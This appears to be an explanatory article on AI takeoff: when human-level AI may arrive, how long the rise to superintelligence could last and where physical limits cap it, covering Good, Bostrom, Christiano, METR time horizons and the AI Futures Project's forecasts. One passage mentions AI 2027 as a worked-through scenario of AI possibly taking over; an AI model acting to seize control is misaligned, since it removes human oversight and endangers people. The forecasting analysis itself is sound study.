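# AI takeoff: when it begins, how long it lasts and where physical limits stop it

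## What are the three questions, and why keep them apart?

AI takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to superintelligence. Human-level AI can do virtually all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued about such a rise since the early 1960s, and AI companies and policy researchers now plan around it. They disagree about when takeoff will begin, how long it will last and how capable AI can become before it stops improving. A person can answer any one of these three questions without settling the others, but everyday phrases such as "slow takeoff" make them easy to confuse.

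The three questions can be separated on a graph with calendar time on the horizontal axis and the capability of the most advanced AI on the vertical axis. Two horizontal lines mark human level and, above it, superintelligence. The capability curve starts below both lines, crosses the lower one and later the upper one, and eventually flattens. The time until takeoff runs from today until the curve crosses the human-level line. The takeoff duration is the calendar time between the two crossings or, more generally, between a stated starting milestone and a stated finishing one. The ceiling is the height at which the curve flattens, whether because of physics or something else. Shifting the whole curve to the right lengthens the time until takeoff but doesn't change the duration or the ceiling. Two curves can also be identical up to superintelligence and then flatten at very different heights.

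The vertical axis has no agreed unit. Many forecasters use effective compute as a stand-in, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, one arithmetic operation used to train AI with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. A hundredfold increase in computing power and a tenfold improvement in software together increase effective compute a thousandfold, or by three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, but not how much ability each further order of magnitude adds, which partly determines the height of the ceiling.

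The position of the horizontal lines also matters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym of human-level AI, as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also report a large survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. A forecaster who moves the starting line that far changes both the wait and the duration without changing any belief about the technology.

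### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) addressed all three questions in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He guessed 1978 for the date. On speed, he reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate such a machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than it ever had. Good also considered a possible ceiling, where machines might become superb at translation and information retrieval but still write music and poetry that gifted people found uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

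Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, finished in 1964 and published in 1965, contains the argument that made him famous. If a machine could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The loop in this argument is now called recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

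Good's definition shows that the loop can start, but not how fast it runs. A machine might need ten years to design its successor, and the successor another ten to achieve a smaller gain. Good needed a further claim to argue that intelligence would rise steeply, and he made one in reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television that nobody should bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave very little support for that figure, and most later work on takeoff duration tries to replace it with evidence.

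Good first gave 1978 as the date for an ultraintelligent machine, then retreated to the view that one was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed. Their failure counts against his sense of timing, though 1978 was only a guess, for which he gave no argument. It is almost no evidence against his claim about what would happen once such a machine existed, because the century ended without one and the claim was never tested.

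### Bostrom's milestones and speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the date and the speed as separate questions in the 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, reprinted in 2006, argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and separately asked how fast superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The distinction became standard through chapter 4 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which contains the graph most later writers have in mind.

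Bostrom's curve starts far below the human baseline, which he defines as the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. Takeoff begins when a machine reaches that baseline. The civilization baseline is higher, and a single system reaches it by matching the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He fixes both baselines at about their 2014 level, so they do not rise if people get smarter in the meantime. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above humanity's combined abilities. The definitions given above run from a skilled human to a system far better than the best humans. Bostrom's start and end points are further apart, so the same curve yields a longer takeoff on his milestones.

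As the system improves, it may pass the crossover, the point beyond which most of its further improvement comes from its own work rather than from the work of others. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group post on the chapter, uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes web searches 10% faster. If its employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time, they save 0.05% of it, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to have a noticeable effect. Now suppose Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, fed them and drove them to work, and all improved by 10% at once. The employees might become nearly 10% more productive, and Google would be at the crossover.

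Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three speeds by asking what people could do while one was under way.

| Speed | Duration | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Adapt existing systems, with little time for analysis or for building new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, try approaches in sequence, negotiate treaties |

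The classes leave gaps (a six-week takeoff fits none of them), but this matters little if we read them as a scale of how much time people would have to react. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, based on an equation that compares the effort put into improving a system with the difficulty of improving it.

He also explained why the date and the duration need separate evidence. The difficulty of reaching human level affects the date, while the difficulty of improving from there affects the duration. He warned against assuming that the later step must be harder because it starts from a more advanced level. His example is whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software. The first emulation might require hundreds of scanning machines and great advances in image interpretation, but improving an existing one is a matter of changing code. Someone who knew everything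 about the scanners could predict when the first emulation would arrive but would know almost nothing about how quickly programmers could make it smarter.

Bostrom's figure has labels for "time until takeoff" and "takeoff duration" but none for a ceiling. In the text, he adds only that a system might keep gaining capacity after takeoff is complete. In the caption, he raises a different question, how large a share of the world economy will take part. The economist Robin Hanson based his main objection on that question when he reviewed the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson found it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at pretty much all mental tasks, perhaps after centuries. But he could not accept that a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would innovate faster than everyone else combined. Someone who agrees with him could still expect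 a short takeoff, provided that many companies go through it together.

The third question, how far above human level AI could rise, therefore came from elsewhere. Good had raised the question of a ceiling in 1962, but the one he had in mind was below human genius. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it meets physical limits. A commenter on the paper, under the name OscarD, then proposed summarising the whole graph with a few numbers: the date the transition starts, how long it takes, the height of the plateau and the date it is reached. OscarD's plateau begins when progress drops back below its 2025 pace. This definition is useful because slow progress can continue for a very long time after it stops mattering.

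### Four forecasters

Imagine four forecasters. The first, Ana, expects human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence three months later. Bostrom describes a world in which she would be right: programmers lack one key insight for decades but work out everything else, and when somebody finds it, AI leaps from below human level to far above. Ana could also be right without a missing insight. A commenter on a post discussed below imagines that existing methods would work with enough computing power, and that the first transformative systems would take 3 × 10³³ operations to train and superintelligence 10³⁴. Both numbers are enormous, so the wait is long, but the second is only about three times the first, and developers might cross that gap in a year.

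If a system built with today's methods did one skilled job after another without help, Ana would have to move her 2060 date earlier. She could keep her three-month estimate, because the system's arrival would be little evidence of what comes after it. She would drop that estimate if human-level systems worked on AI research and each round of improvement took longer than the last.

Boris expects human-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2055. He thinks training runs, chip factories and experiments take a certain amount of time, however able the researcher. Some people have advocated something like this combination of an early start and a slow takeoff, at least as something to hope for. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for it from OpenAI's public position, although neither of the post's two authors fully accepted that case.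 Boris's slow takeoff would be in doubt if an AI company stopped adding chips and its software still improved at an increasing rate. If human-level AI slipped to 2035, he would be wrong about the date but could still expect takeoff to last 26 years.

Chen and Dalia both expect human-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030. Chen thinks that the curve flattens soon afterwards, with AI clearly better than any human expert and not much better than that. Dalia thinks that it has more than twenty orders of magnitude of effective compute still to climb and that each of them will add ability. Since they predict the same curve up to 2030, neither the date of takeoff nor its pace can decide between them. The evidence that could lies in fields where AI has already passed the best humans. If performance there keeps rising with every order of magnitude, Chen should reconsider. Dalia should do so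 if additional compute buys less and less, or if chips turn out to be much nearer their physical limits than she supposed. (Had Chen put the ceiling *below* superintelligence, takeoff would have no finish and its duration no value, one of several places where an answer to one question constrains another.)

Some forecasters hold other combinations of views. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and, as a separate judgment, that recursive self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion. Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published the following month, allows for a middle case, in which recursive self-improvement brings important growth but not an explosion.

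### The trouble with "slow" and "fast"

In much of the AI literature, the meaning of "slow takeoff" comes largely from *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This differs from the ordinary meaning, which is a takeoff that takes a long time. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy in 2014 at fifteen years, or a little under 5% a year, so the "slow" scenario begins with growth at about four times the 2014 rate.

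Christiano went further and argued that slow takeoff means AI changes the world *sooner*, because weaker systems will already have had large effects by the time superintelligence is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, objected in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later, counting from today. On the graph he considered correct, the "slow" line starts to rise shortly before the "fast" line peaks, and peaks after it.

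Christiano and Yudkowsky are each right about a different comparison. Christiano holds fixed the date when superintelligence becomes possible and asks what comes before it, while Yudkowsky compares the two camps' complete forecasts, including their dates. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* puts forward a stronger version of Christiano's point. In a gradual takeoff, people use each generation of AI to build the next from early on, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI tends to contribute little to AI research until near the end. A gradual takeoff may therefore reach every level of capability earlier, including superintelligence. Some invented dates show the three possibilities side by side.

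| Level | Sudden takeoff | Gradual, with early AI speeding up research | Gradual, as Yudkowsky draws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI useful in AI research | 2039 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Human-level AI | 2040 | 2034 | 2043 |
| Superintelligence | 2040, days later | 2038 | 2050 |

In the middle column, takeoff lasts four years instead of a few days, yet it ends two years before the sudden one begins. Whether the real world resembles that column depends on how much help weaker AI gives to research, and we can't determine that by calling takeoff "slow" or "fast".

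The post warned that policymakers may take "slow takeoff" to mean they have more time. Its writer had long understood the term to mean a takeoff that lasts longer in calendar time. A commenter recalled people who dismissed Yudkowsky as science fiction and recommended Christiano as the sensible alternative, unaware that Christiano's "slow" takeoff was something like the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed. If that revolution took 150 years, the slow takeoff would take eighteen months, though another commenter thought Christiano had more like five to ten years in mind. The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements, and its readers added a dozen more pairs. The best suggestion in the thread was to drop the pairs and have forecasters name a start, an end and the length of time between them, because one person's "slow" is more than ten years and another's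 is more than six months.

### Duration and continuity

"Smooth" and "sharp" describe continuity, or whether progress jumps, rather than how long takeoff lasts. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and gives its size in years of past progress. If a score has risen by two points a year and a new system adds twenty at once, the jump equals ten years of past progress.

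A takeoff without any jump can still be short. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though neighbouring points differ little in height. Davidson expected this kind of takeoff at the time. He forecast about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Depending on the scale, a continuous trend can also look like a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over ten thousand years fits a single accelerating trend, even though the industrial revolution looks like a sudden explosion on it, and classifies such trends as "continuous, but fast".

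The reverse combination, a sudden jump to human-level AI followed by slow progress, gets less attention. Ben Garfinkel's *On Classic Arguments for AI Discontinuities* (2020) separates the "sudden emergence" of AGI from an "explosive aftermath", two hypotheses that people tend to treat as one. A laboratory could stumble on the insight that Ana is waiting for, go from mediocre systems to human-level AI in a month, and then take thirty years to go the rest of the way because every further gain needed new factories and long experiments.

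## How do forecasters estimate the time until takeoff?

Most forecasts of when takeoff will begin extrapolate a trend. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown fairly steadily, such as computing power, revenue or the length of the tasks AI can complete. They then decide what value would mark the start of takeoff and calculate when the trend will reach that value. The forecast can be wrong because the trend changes or because the forecaster chose the wrong value.

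Many recent forecasts predict milestones in AI research instead of human-level AI, because AI that does research could make later advances arrive sooner. Two such milestones are the Automated Coder, which can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all the human AI researchers there unnecessary. Neither requires any knowledge of law or medicine, so either could arrive before human-level AI, and a forecast of one is not quite a forecast of when takeoff begins.

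### Expert surveys

In the survey of AI researchers mentioned above, the choice of milestone moved the median date by 69 years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, notes that answers also differed hugely depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. This gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, since a settled view would give consistent answers to both forms of the question.

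The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about the date. Forecasters who defer to experts also have to choose which ones. At the end of 2025, a combined forecast from the sites Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds of AGI by 2030, while Anthropic spoke of 2027 and OpenAI of 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged Anthropic's date unlikely. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but called it unfortunate that there were no intermediate predictions outsiders could have checked.

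### Computing power and the human brain

An older method is to estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs and extrapolate the growth of computing power until machines match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029 that same year and has kept to that date. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

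A computer as fast as a brain is of little use without the right software, so in a 2020 report the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to *train* a system comparable to the brain. She also allowed for expected improvements in algorithms, which made hers a forecast about effective compute. Her median forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050. Davidson's 2023 model set its training requirement in the same way. It originally gave a date of 2040, but with newer data on chips and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

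The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people expected at the time. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look much better now than they did in 2001. But Moravec's prediction of 2010 was wrong, and he later changed it to 2040. Forecasters using the method arrived at 2010, 2028, 2029, 2040 and 2050, and with a spread that wide, some were likely to end up close.

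### Revenue

The AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in about six years and reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The project admits there is something silly about this calculation. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, and it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. The method still deserves some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

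The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, related revenue to a measure of AI ability instead of to the date. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmark scores. The forecasters extended that trend and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. This method allows for slower data-centre construction or faster progress from automated research, but it still depends on the revenue guess.

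### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks measure ability more directly than revenue does. The one that forecasters rely on most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

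p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times are those of someone new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. A programmer who knew the code would be quicker,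 so a task at an eight-hour horizon would take an experienced employee much less than a working day.

In early 2025 the best models had horizons of under two hours, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. It attributed much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a large share of the available computing power.

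There was no sign of that by November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

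Forecasters who extended the older trend have mostly been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave 40 hours, about a working week, as her 80th percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, with a METR confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On a separate benchmark, where models must answer without writing out their reasoning, researchers using data up to April 2026 expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

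Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but testing this would require more data from METR.

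Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons was within this easier range, which today's models far exceed.

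The horizon also depends on the kind of work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies. METR's November update included work that needs more judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

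### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Take a current horizon of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a threshold of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings or about 20 months. Counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026, the date is July 2028. Other choices give other dates:

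| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Three working years | 7.2 | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| One hundred working years | 12.3 | July 2030 | January 2034 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough to automate coding or whether it would take a hundred-year one, which is why the table's first and last rows are included. He meant the 80% horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds four times out of five. This is shorter than the 50% horizon, so using it would make every date in the table later.

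A change in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait, while an error in the threshold or the current horizon only adds or removes a few doublings. At the faster rate, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 changes the wait by about four months, and Redwood Research's factor of 20 changes it by about sixteen. The faster trend has therefore had a large effect on forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that, with doublings every 170 days, AI is about four years from completing month-long tasks at 80% reliability.

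Kokotajlo and his colleagues doubt that the doubling time will stay constant. They expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. This moves the one-year threshold only from July to March 2028, but it moves the hundred-year threshold from July 2030 to January 2029. Forecasters can't yet tell with confidence whether doubling times are shrinking, because this kind of speed-up at first looks much like the temporary boost from a new training method.

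### The AI Futures Model

AI may speed up AI research, and growth in chips and staff may slow. Either could change the trend, but a simple extrapolation does not account for them. The AI Futures Project built its model to include both. It simulates a leading AI company in three stages, using the same equations throughout.

The first stage ends when the Automated Coder arrives. More computing power and better software raise effective compute, which raises coding ability. As AI takes over more of the coding, the company can set up experiments faster, so its software improves faster and effective compute grows faster. In the original version of the model, the forecaster chose a time horizon that would mark the Automated Coder's arrival.

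In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder can carry out any experiment quickly, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth the computing power. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research before the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.

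In the third stage, AI does all the research, and full self-improvement begins. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

The forecasters base some inputs on measurements of existing models' time horizons and records of how quickly AI has moved through the range of human performance on various tests. They project the growth of computing power and staff from past figures. Other inputs are what the group calls "intuitive guesses". These include the horizon that would amount to an Automated Coder and how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow, which are among the most important inputs. The estimate for the value of research taste rests partly on data and partly on guesswork. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had estimated that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment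 as a median one. In August 2026 he raised this to 4 times, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation of AI's research taste. To allow for this uncertainty, the program runs many simulations, each with different values drawn from the forecaster's ranges, and the forecast is the spread of the results.

In August the group also found a quantity with a clearer threshold, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the excess over 1 is what grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

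Setting the threshold now takes less guesswork than before, but estimating the present uplift takes more. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

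### From AI 2027 to the update of November 2026

The group became known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they wrote it because many people said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through such a future from start to finish. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, summarises the timeline: coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

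The scenario was not the group's median forecast. One of the models behind it predicted a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, for January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Lifland distrusted the early dates and gave 2030 as his own median.

By December 2025 the AI Futures Model's forecast for the superhuman coder had moved to December 2031, five years later than the earlier of those two dates. Hardly any of the change came from new events. About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The old model had a bug in this estimate and also ignored that software improvements get harder to find. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and revised parameters, mostly about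 the time-horizon trend, added the last.

Forecasts then began to move earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, in line with METR's new data. He had also lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The second change, which rests on one person's impression of one model, moves the date about six months earlier on a simple extrapolation with four-month doublings.

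The August update moved the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo gained confidence because time horizons, revenue and coding uplift all gave him much the same answer. However, according to a footnote, the forecasters may have subconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed what they already believed.

The largest shift towards earlier dates came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, the chance of this had been less than 4%. All of the update's contributors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive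 in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is somewhat beyond human-level AI.

| Published | Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 time-horizon model | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, median parameters | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
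| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, 50% chance | Superhuman AI Researcher | Before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All contributors, "likely" | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The November update used several methods. Most extend a recent trend and leave out any further speed-up from automation. The filtered version of the AI Futures Model keeps only the simulations in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and tracks what happens next in them.

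| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of research staff, as they report it | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 |

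The filtered model gives the earliest date because, in the typical simulation that passes the filter, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher and automation keeps speeding up progress. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved later because this implied slower growth. Davidson's toy model assumes that better software alone can sustain accelerating progress, so its date depends on that assumption.

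All but one of these dates fall in 2027, but they are less independent than they look. Several of the methods rely on either the METR assessment or the automation figures, and both describe a single company, Anthropic. The filtered result also rests on a small and unusual group of simulations, because the original model gave the observed speed-up a very low probability. If the model was wrong about the present because its equations omit something, those simulations may be wrong about the future too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. The February 2027 forecast can be checked soon.

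Over twenty months, the group's central dates moved from 2027–28 to 2031 and back to 2027. METR's measured trend steepened during that time, but that doesn't explain why the dates moved about four years later and then back. Most of the movement came from changes in the equations and the guessed inputs, which suggests that the median from such a model can be off by several years even when its data are sound.

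The group's comparison of events with the AI 2027 scenario has been steadier. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the figure was 70–90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method needs no theory of how AI speeds up research, but it assumes that the scenario, having been roughly right about 2025 and 2026, also has the later steps in the right order.

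### Other forecasters, and the case for a long wait

Others moved their dates in the same weeks. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to the METR assessment. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that many of them should have moved their dates months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

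In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards the view that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Most of these dates are also conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or a deliberate slowdown by the companies. Predicting the actual date also requires accounting for politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that AI forecasters have a much worse record on politics than on capabilities.

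Forecasts of a long wait are less common among people who publish detailed models, but they exist. In July 2026, before the METR assessment, Ord thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Even the AI Futures Project's forecasts have long tails. In December 2025 Lifland's median for automated coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. The project's model gave a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, lowered that to 80% because he thought it was overconfident.

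One argument for the long tail, made in *METR Time Horizons*, is that AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending on chips for many more years, because after 2030 each further step would cost trillions of dollars. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, progress would depend on gradual gains in efficiency, and the wait could last many more years. But the post also notes that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 didn't require computing power to grow faster than before, which weakens its argument.

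The other argument is that AI may keep improving at work a computer can check without improving much at work that needs judgment. Time horizons could then keep doubling without AI replacing human researchers. The rejected evaluations in METR's November update support this view. Halstead counters with preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though P-Zero tested taste only on tasks with verifiable answers.

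## How can one tell whether takeoff has begun?

Takeoff begins when AI reaches human level, but AI speeds up its own development before that. A programmer who lets an AI system write half her code is already a weak part of Good's loop, and the change from that to a laboratory where AI does all the research is gradual. METR raised this problem in May 2026 in its review of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

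Observers therefore look for a change of pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for such a change. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly automation rather than more computing power or other inputs.

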